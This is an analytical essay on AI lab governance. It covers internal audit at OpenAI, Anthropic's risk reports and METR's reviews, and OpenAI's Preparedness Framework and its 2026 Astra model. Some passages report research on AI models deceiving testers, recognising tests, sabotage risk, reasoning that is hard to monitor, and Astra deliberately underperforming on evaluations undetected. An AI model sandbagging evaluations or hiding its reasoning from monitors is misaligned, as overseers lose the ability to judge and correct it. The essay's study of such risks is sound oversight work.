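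Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lab skipped a required safety review before a release, and the chief executive tells the board that everything is in order. (The numbers here are invented.) If he admits half of all skipped reviews, his reassurance lowers the chance to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.9), or about 5%. If he never admits them, the chance stays at 10%, because he would have said the same thing whether or not the lab had skipped the review.

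If someone who reports to the board separately and finds 80% of skipped reviews also finds nothing, the chance that a review was skipped falls to about 1% with the candid chief executive and about 2% with the other one. The second source removes most of the risk even if the chief executive can't be trusted, so the directors don't need to judge his character first. Over several releases, they can also learn how reliable he is by comparing his reports with the independent ones. This helps an honest chief executive too. If some of Altman's misstatements were innocent mix-ups, an early check could have shown that before four directors stopped believing anything he said.

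OpenAI's new board adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, added committees and opened an anonymous hotline for staff. It later formed a Safety and Security Committee. The hotline gives directors another source of information, but they learn from it only what someone decides to report. The published list of changes does not include a unit whose job is to seek out information.

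### How internal audit works

Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed that AI labs have an internal audit function, a permanent unit that checks risk management for the board and usually reports to the directors on its audit committee. Such units are a standard part of corporate governance, particularly in banking. Schuett later revised the argument in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) to cover the events at OpenAI.

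The three lines model is the usual description of internal audit's place in a company. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, who carry the main responsibility for its risks. The second line is specialists who help and challenge them, such as risk, security and compliance staff. Internal audit is the third line, and it takes no part in building the product or running the safeguards, so it has no work of its own to defend when it examines them.

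A chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk management, tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. A lab's safety team runs evaluations and designs safeguards, so its members can't give an independent opinion on their own tests, however sincere they are.

In the earlier example, a tester's note about an unreliable test became a slide that read "biological risk: low". A risk officer who sees only the slide will pass the error on to the board. An auditor would pick a few statements from the slides and trace each one back to the original test logs. The auditor could see that the slide doesn't match the tester's note without knowing whether the model is dangerous. The finding would go straight to the board, bypassing the steps that all the other channels share.

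Schuett gives four reasons to expect faults in a lab's evaluations. The lab may not test for some dangerous ability. Test results may not carry over to real use. The people who run tests during training are often the same people who are building the model and want to ship it. And most tests record only what a model does, so a model that could deceive its testers would pass. Auditors could question how the lab chose its tests, try to predict later results from early ones, and sit in when staff discuss how to interpret a result. Auditors with enough technical skill could also try to demonstrate deception themselves.

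Schuett also wants auditors to examine security, for example by hiring outside experts to attack the lab's systems, and to verify that the lab follows its own safety framework. The frameworks he discusses contain commitments to pause if safeguards are inadequate. A pause is very expensive, so everyone involved has a motive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors would not always detect this from documents, so he suggests that they also interview staff and attend meetings. They could also receive concerns from employees who don't trust their managers, though he admits that this is not a typical task for auditors.

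### Which missing facts would an auditor have found?

Schuett calls the OpenAI affair a cautionary example but writes that it is hard to tell "what, if anything" internal audit would have changed. It is easier to consider each missing fact separately, assuming the allegations are true.

| Alleged missing fact | What an auditor could have compared | Likely to come out? |
|---|---|---|
| Only one GPT-4 enhancement had approval | Board minutes with the safety board's records | Yes |
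| The lawyers had not cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review | Altman's statement with Kwon's answer | Yes, if Murati or the records raised the question |
| Altman owned the Startup Fund | Ownership papers with declared interests | Yes |
| Microsoft ran a test in India without approval | Known deployments with approvals | Probably, but late |
| ChatGPT was about to launch | Release plans with the board's agenda | Perhaps |
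| Altman told executives contradictory things | Interviews with several executives | Doubtful |

An auditor would have done best with the GPT-4 approvals, because they could have checked the number given to the board against the committee's records, perhaps in an afternoon. The test in India would have been harder to catch, since Microsoft ran it on its own service and OpenAI's auditor would have had no right to inspect Microsoft's systems. Auditors also tend to work to a yearly plan, so they might have discovered the test months after people had used the model. That would have been too late to prevent it, but the auditor could still have told the board that Microsoft had ignored the companies' shared committee.

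The failure to tell OpenAI's board about ChatGPT before its release was a different kind of omission. Many people at the company knew about the launch, so no investigator was needed to discover it. The directors needed a rule stating which launches staff had to tell them about in advance. An auditor could have pointed out that no such rule existed, or that staff were ignoring it, but might not have thought to tell the directors about this particular product.

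Auditors are least suited to investigating the complaint that seems to have mattered most to the directors, the chief executive's general pattern of behaviour. They mainly examine procedures and records. A finding that the chief executive tells people what they want to hear would rest on interviews, as Sutskever's memo did, and a cautious auditor might leave it out. Still, with internal audit, the directors would have had two or three confirmed discrepancies by early 2023 and could have responded with something much milder than dismissal, such as having the safety board send its decisions straight to them.

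It is less clear that better evidence would have made the dismissal last. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, but within five days they learned that they could not use it in practice. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever, who had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, signed a letter calling for Altman's reinstatement, and later said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. The board had given staff almost no explanation, and a documented finding might have won some of them over. But their livelihoods and shares would still have depended on the company surviving.

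### Friction, capture and a shortage of auditors

Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a lab down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its risk assessments. Correcting them and repeating the work might have added weeks or months. He argues that this delay would have been good for society and possibly for the company. He cites Google, whose parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is better evidence that embarrassing errors hurt a company than that dangerous ones do. A lab that releases a risky model without incident loses nothing by rushing, so leaders who think only of the company will value the auditor less than the public would.

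Management can also capture auditors who are formally independent. Executives decide whether auditors get prompt answers, good office space and invitations to the right meetings, and an auditor may hope to move into management one day. Schuett regards staying independent as a constant struggle for any audit unit and recommends outside auditors as a complement. A board can also protect the unit by deciding who leads it, what that person earns and when they go, and by meeting them without executives in the room. This protection depends on the board's own independence, which is lacking if most directors are close to the chief executive. Sutskever testified that before the autumn of 2023 he had been waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

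The third limit is staffing, because few candidates understand both auditing and advanced AI. There is also no established method for auditing a lab's risk management. Schuett suggests hiring some professional auditors and teaching them about AI, and training some AI governance experts as auditors. This seems workable, because much of the job doesn't require deep technical skill. Any competent person can check whether the board was told the correct number of approvals, for example. But judging whether a model is hiding an ability from its testers takes a researcher, and labs compete fiercely for researchers.

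More checking can also make directors less attentive. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", in which a board receives reports from so many uncoordinated sources that it stops absorbing them. In other industries, internal audit addresses this by coordinating the various checks and giving the board one combined report. But this adds a step that every warning must pass. A lab could reduce the risk this creates by letting outside assessors write directly to the board whenever they disagree with the combined report.

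Internal audit can only inform the board. An auditor can report that someone granted a waiver but, unlike NASA's technical authority, cannot refuse one. Internal audit can therefore correct ignorance and, to some extent, misjudgement. If directors and executives agree to accept a danger for commercial reasons, the auditor can do little more than make sure the decision is recorded.

### How many labs have such structures

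When Schuett wrote, none of the leading labs appeared to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. He relied on public information, so some may have had them under other names. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, provides the fullest later count. It scores the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

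Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The median for risk governance, which covers decision-making, advisory and challenge functions, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency, was 20%. The median for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic described a comparable post in detail, and it scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

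Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance. Governance had the widest gap between the median and the best available practice. They suggest that governance may be easier to improve because labs can borrow from older industries, while parts of risk analysis still need new methods. This supports Schuett's view that labs are neglecting an obvious step, since a company can appoint an auditor without any new discovery about AI.

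The percentages measure what companies wrote down, not what they do, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the subjectivity of scoring. A company might have capable auditors and never mention them in its framework, or mention them and give them nothing to do. Listed companies such as Microsoft usually have internal auditors anyway, but these auditors may never look at a model evaluation. The standard comes from an earlier SaferAI proposal, so a low score partly means that a company disagrees with SaferAI about what a framework should contain. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its score describes an older version.

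### What experts recommend

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures that AI companies could take. One was a governance package made up of board risk committees, chief risk officers, ethics boards, internal audit teams and rules requiring several people to authorise a decision. Between 59% and 79% of the experts agreed that the package would reduce risk, depending on which of four kinds of harm they were considering, and 99% thought it technically feasible. For third-party audits of models before release, agreement ranged from 62% to 87%. A 2023 survey led by Schuett also covered internal audit, among many other possible practices.

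The experts' agreement is not evidence that internal audit works, because they were giving their expectations and, with no lab known to have an internal audit function, had no results to go on. They also judged the whole package at once, so nobody can tell how many would have supported internal audit by itself. Only 7.9% of them, or six people, worked in industry, where they might have seen how a lab treats an unwelcome report. Uuk and colleagues also list as a limitation that their results assume the law requires each measure, companies carry it out well and competent regulators supervise it. This limitation is serious for voluntary internal audit, which cannot meet the first and third conditions unless the law changes. Schuett himself expects regulation to be necessary eventually.

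Studies from other industries come closer to measuring an effect. Schuett cites research that associates internal audit with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These are mostly correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to invest in good auditors. Internal audit has also failed. The American bank Wells Fargo had a large internal audit department during the years when its employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for.

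A lab's board could, with little effort, get better evidence about the lab by asking one person from outside the management chain to compare the last twenty statements it received about safety reviews with the original records. If all twenty matched, the directors would have some reason to trust what they hear, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 14% (at that rate, the chance of finding no error in twenty is 0.86^20, or about 5%). If three did not match, the directors would know they had a problem before anyone had to write a secret memo.

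## Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

An internal auditor can find out that a board was told the wrong number of approvals, but may not be able to judge whether the tests support a rating of low biological risk. That requires someone to write down the whole argument and let others challenge it. Anthropic has done this since 2025. Its main outside critic has been METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI models can do on their own.

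### From test results to a signature

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's safety framework. The first version, from September 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic instead required staff to argue that a model is still far enough from each dangerous ability, because fixed tests might miss new risks or prove too cautious. Scores no longer determine a decision on their own, so staff have to explain what the scores mean. Since February 2026 they have done so in regular risk reports.

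Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires a report every three to six months. The report must cover at least four dangers: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, sabotage by a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend), and automated research, especially into AI itself. For each danger, the company's specialists describe the test results and safeguards, then estimate how much risk remains. They must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

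Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders to comment. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then receive the decision, the report and the internal comments.

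Sending the comments along with the report is a good rule because it lets Anthropic's directors read the objections next to the conclusion. NASA's programme manager never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected. But the directors read the comments after the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, has decided. The one exception is when a report justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The board and the trust must then both approve the report, which is the closest the trust comes to having a veto.

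The trust has more influence over outside review, which it can demand for any report. Otherwise, a full review is compulsory only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and has a public version that leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusion. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the trust had not requested a review by the time of the August 2026 report. METR's early reviews therefore depended on Anthropic's willingness to be reviewed.

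Employees are another check. Under the policy, at least 200 of them must receive the full text, and they are expected to object if the public version hides something important. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received the full text. Anthropic now gives most staff a lightly redacted version, because some of the information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it means fewer people can spot an error.

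### The pledge that version 3.0 dropped

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could introduce at once, version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required it to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime, but not necessarily to stop. Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

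Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

The argument assumes that competitors would not slow down if Anthropic paused, and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier prevents more harm than its models add. Both may be true. But any lab can say the same about itself, and Anthropic is judging its own case when it would lose money by pausing.

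Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic must delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if a competitor without strong safety measures is close behind, which is when the pressure to continue is greatest. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic can still pause voluntarily in that case.

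The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, and called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". GovAI's analysis is more favourable to the reporting system, because the system lets Anthropic signal that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high even if the company continues AI development. Version 3.0 therefore requires Anthropic's leaders to find out and disclose more about the danger, but weakens their obligation to act on it.

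### Two reports on sabotage

Anthropic published its first report of this kind in October 2025, as practice for future obligations. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the models in use that summer, might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Much of the argument relied on the models' similarity to earlier ones. Anthropic told METR how much more computation had gone into the new models, so METR could check a claim that the public had to take on trust.

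Anthropic published its report with an internal review by two of the report authors' colleagues, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. METR's reviewers read drafts with and without redactions and interviewed Anthropic staff for their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). They agreed with the report's conclusion.

METR's follow-up questions also helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about training methods that might have made a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. The relevant knowledge was apparently split between people who compared what they knew only because an outsider needed a consistent answer. METR acknowledged that its review assumed many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and that its procedure would not withstand a developer who tried to game it.

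The next report, in February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. Under the rules then in force, Anthropic had to write a detailed case about sabotage once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It wrote the report anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. This was a sensible way to handle doubt about a threshold, though writing a report early is much easier than delaying a product.

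METR (2026) received the report's text, including five passages omitted from the public version. It also received a draft review by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. It reviewed the 11 February version and a revised 3 March version separately, and published both reviews.

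### How "very low" held up

The first report under version 3.0 also dates from February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argues that there is very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Such automation could be dangerous because weapons or AI itself might advance faster than anyone could respond.

The argument had three steps. Opus 4.6 could not do the full job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. AI research is the field the company understands best, so it can serve as an early indicator for other fields. And as long as a model cannot fully automate research, the risk is low.

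Anthropic could no longer settle the first step with tests, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of independent work. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the report, the wording of the survey and some results from monitoring whether Anthropic's research was speeding up. METR could also use everything it had seen for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, including the five passages, the draft internal review and the answers to its questions.

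The survey questions mattered most. The lowest answer staff could choose was a chance below 50% that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. Five people first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and wrote that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more doubtful on reflection, but one of them never directly answered the question.

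METR made nine objections and rated each by severity. A "significant" objection casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't change METR's view of the conclusion.

| METR's objection | Severity | Dropped after promised corrections? |
|---|---|---|
| The report counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Yes |
| The report left out that the survey assumed only "modest" improvements to the model's tools | Minor | Yes |
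| The lowest possible answer was "below 50%" | Significant | No |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their work badly | Significant | No |
| Nobody argued explicitly that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant | No |
| AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it | Significant | No |
| Following up with the five worried staff could push answers towards low risk | Minor | No |
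| The survey's title and wording suggested the expected answer | Minor | No |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | No |

The objection about partial automation is the most important because it would apply even if the survey had been perfect. If AI did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results, and people only chose the direction of research, the work would not be fully automated, but progress could be much faster. METR therefore did not accept that ruling out full automation was enough.

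METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence. It was persuaded by its own tests and by the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not have the evidence from those months when it released the model. Its leaders did have some evidence that was not in the report, such as examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found informative but still not sufficient. On METR's account, then, Anthropic reached the right conclusion with an argument that did not establish it. Anthropic should be more worried by this than reassured by METR's agreement, because the same method might fail on a more dangerous model.

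METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the review. The original assesses the report as it stood that day. The updated version drops two objections because METR expected Anthropic to revise the report to state that one person had not answered and to add the word "modest". METR recommends that readers use the original.

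Publishing both versions was the right decision. With only the updated one, readers would not have learned that Anthropic had misdescribed its main piece of evidence, and the correction would have looked like the company's own work. The comparison also shows that two changes of wording were enough to raise METR's rating for the presentation of the evidence from "significant issue" to "sufficient", but left all the significant objections to the reasoning in place. Answering those would have required a better survey or a new argument.

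Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it did not, and it made no redactions. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed a veto. That gave METR some protection, though a reviewer who hopes to be invited back may still soften a criticism.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second risk report, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse. According to the blog, the company was less confident about the risk from automated research, which it still rated "low", because its best tests no longer distinguished between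 models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case on misalignment into eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others are that hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations. The largest claims are split into numbered parts, so a critic can say exactly which part fails, as METR did in the spring.

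The report also lists its own limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which is the problem the tester noticed in the earlier example. Thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes such objections without changing its conclusions. Keeping the conclusions can be legitimate if the other evidence is strong, but readers need to see how much the concession lowered Anthropic's confidence. The report also includes a review by Claude, which is a doubtful check on whether Claude can be trusted.

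METR reviewed two sections under different conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a right of veto and again made no redactions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Reviewers who have only the report can catch a bad inference but can't easily discover a fact that the company's staff failed to notice or write down.

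The review of automated research went deeper, because METR was also investigating how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

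The policy's main threshold for automated research now depends largely on the speed of AI progress. Anthropic considers it crossed if models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

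Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic acknowledged that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. METR later estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values on both sides of the twofold threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

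METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which researchers used largely as an assistant while remaining in charge. METR had criticized the February report for overlooking a similar possibility. The finding concerns later models and does not show that "very low" was wrong for Opus 4.6, but it supports METR's view that the report's argument had a serious gap.

Anthropic had adjusted the threshold in July, shortly before the August report. Under the new wording, a model does not cross it if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace of progress constant. The company argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and says the threshold has been hard to define. That is plausible, and people often settle on a definition only after trying to apply it. Still, the company writes the threshold, judges whether a model has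 crossed it, and can change it between reports. A critic comparing one report with the next has to check whether the threshold still means the same thing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, so readers could check only part of it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, which is better than silent redaction, but the public has to trust METR's judgement. METR was once in a similar position when it had to trust Anthropic's answers.

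### Has a report changed a decision?

No published evidence shows that a risk report made Anthropic cancel or delay a model. The public mostly sees reports on models that Anthropic had already decided to use, which weakens this as evidence that the reports have failed. If a draft had persuaded the chief executive to hold a model back, the company might never have announced the model or published the draft.

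Timing also limits what outside reviewers can change. METR's *Updates* dates its review of the February report to 8 May, about three months after Opus 4.6 came out. By the time METR gave its verdict on the July models, Anthropic had finished training two newer ones. Under its policy, Anthropic must send a report to any compulsory reviewer within a week of sending it to the board, and ask for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, and may later require this. Even then, a review might come after Anthropic had started using a model internally, because the company has up to 30 days to publish an analysis once it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

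The reports have had smaller effects. METR's questions about the pilot uncovered a misunderstanding about training, and its criticism in the spring led to a promised correction. The policy also requires each report to discuss changes and lapses in the company's safeguards since the last one, so Anthropic has to revisit its own mistakes. Thezvi's list of topics in the August report includes two that Anthropic might have preferred not to publicise: agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

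A better candidate for a changed decision came in autumn 2026. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The announcement came two weeks after METR called it plausible that the July models were past the early warning threshold. On 30 November, Amodei then postponed the next pre-training run. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company is also moving dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

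Amodei denied that an incident or any well-founded concern had prompted the delay, which makes it harder to credit METR or the risk report. But his company had just gone public, giving him reason to reassure investors, so his statement doesn't rule out that the review influenced him. Anthropic had also been thinking about the pace of its work before METR published. In its roadmap of 19 October, it promised a policy framework on the subject by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

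## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the 2026 decisions to pause or shelve models

OpenAI paused some of its work on one model in August 2026 and shelved another in September. In both cases it named the test results behind the decision, which Anthropic did not do when it postponed its own training run. OpenAI has also published a procedure for such decisions, so outsiders can compare what it did with what it said it would do.

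### From a test result to a decision

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and acceleration of AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It reaches "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well.

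OpenAI first runs automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. The Safeguards Report describes how harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive.

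| Who | Role | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | Write the two reports | The Safety Advisory Group, which can also ask for more tests |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Chief executive or a delegate | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk | The board |
| Board, with its Safety and Security Committee | Can demand reports, review a decision and reverse it | Nobody inside the company |

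The advisory group is much weaker than the technical authority NASA set up after Columbia. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word. The chair also settles any disagreement within the group. OpenAI records the group's reasoning, but its procedure does not require it to send dissenting opinions to the board. Anthropic does send internal comments to its board.

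The board formally has the final say, but its safety committee learns of a decision only if it asks or somebody tells it, because the procedure doesn't require the chief executive to report rejecting the Safety Advisory Group's advice. A rule that every rejected recommendation goes to the committee within a day would take little effort to follow, and it would have helped the directors in 2023, who struggled to find out what safety reviews had concluded. Employees also provide a small check, since they can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

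### Shorter tests and new rules

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers were given days to do work that had taken months on earlier models. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

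Version 2 of the framework, published days later, makes a similar argument. Models now come out more often, so OpenAI wants tests that can keep up and occasional deeper studies to check those tests. This is reasonable for anything a computer can score, but less convincing for something like the tester's odd logs, which somebody has to read and think about.

The first version, from December 2023, had four risk levels and based security measures on how dangerous a model was before OpenAI added safeguards ("pre-mitigation"). Version 2 dropped the two lowest levels. OpenAI also stopped rerunning capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed, and instead assesses each safeguard separately. This was probably an improvement, because a model that refuses a dangerous question in a test may still answer it when an attacker phrases it differently.

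Two other changes made the rules less strict. OpenAI gave lower priority to safety drills, the obvious way to practise stopping. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do this, OpenAI must say so publicly, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor. This exception is tighter than Anthropic's, because OpenAI must keep some safeguards however careless the competitor is.

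OpenAI's separate document on Californian and European law, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. It also requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is a good rule for leaders who tend to explain away bad news, because it makes them write down in advance what would change their minds. OpenAI says the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

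### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. A model has Critical ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

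The *Preparedness Framework* is blunter about Critical models, telling OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI paused only part of the work. It could argue that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, though in May it had written that it treated earlier models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. It could also argue that it had now specified the safeguards. That requirement is easy to meet because OpenAI decides what counts as adequate.

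In April 2025 OpenAI described detailed security controls only for High models, and expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It still hadn't done so when Astra arrived. It announced the rewrite only on 18 August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and doesn't appear to have published the new version before designating Astra as Critical two weeks later. Staff therefore had to work out the safeguards for a Critical model when they already had one and a product was waiting to be released.

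OpenAI also put its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to a company statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It had already paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Both pauses came after the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, which was not involved in that incident.

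On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra as the first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of those flaws in training. Staff therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's browser that runs web programs. During that test, Astra found and used two unknown flaws. In an expert-led assessment, it also broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. These results are strong evidence that the designation was right, and OpenAI published them although a lower rating would have been more convenient.

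On the same day, OpenAI declined to say when Astra would be broadly available, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released the model on 3 September, two days later and four weeks after the first warning. Ordinary users got a version with strict limits on cyber work, and a small group of testers got access for advanced work. It is unclear how much of the four weeks was delay, since OpenAI had not announced a release date before the warning.

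For misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its rules, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. This doesn't estimate how often real attacks succeed, because OpenAI has other layers of protection, but it does mean that refusals alone could not have justified the release.

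The evidence on Astra's own behaviour was also mixed. In simulated tests that tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of solving their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected when told to. Astra's perfect score is less reassuring if it can hide what it is doing. OpenAI replies that the evasion appeared mostly under instruction and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. OpenAI's leaders knew about this weakness, published it and went ahead with extra monitoring.

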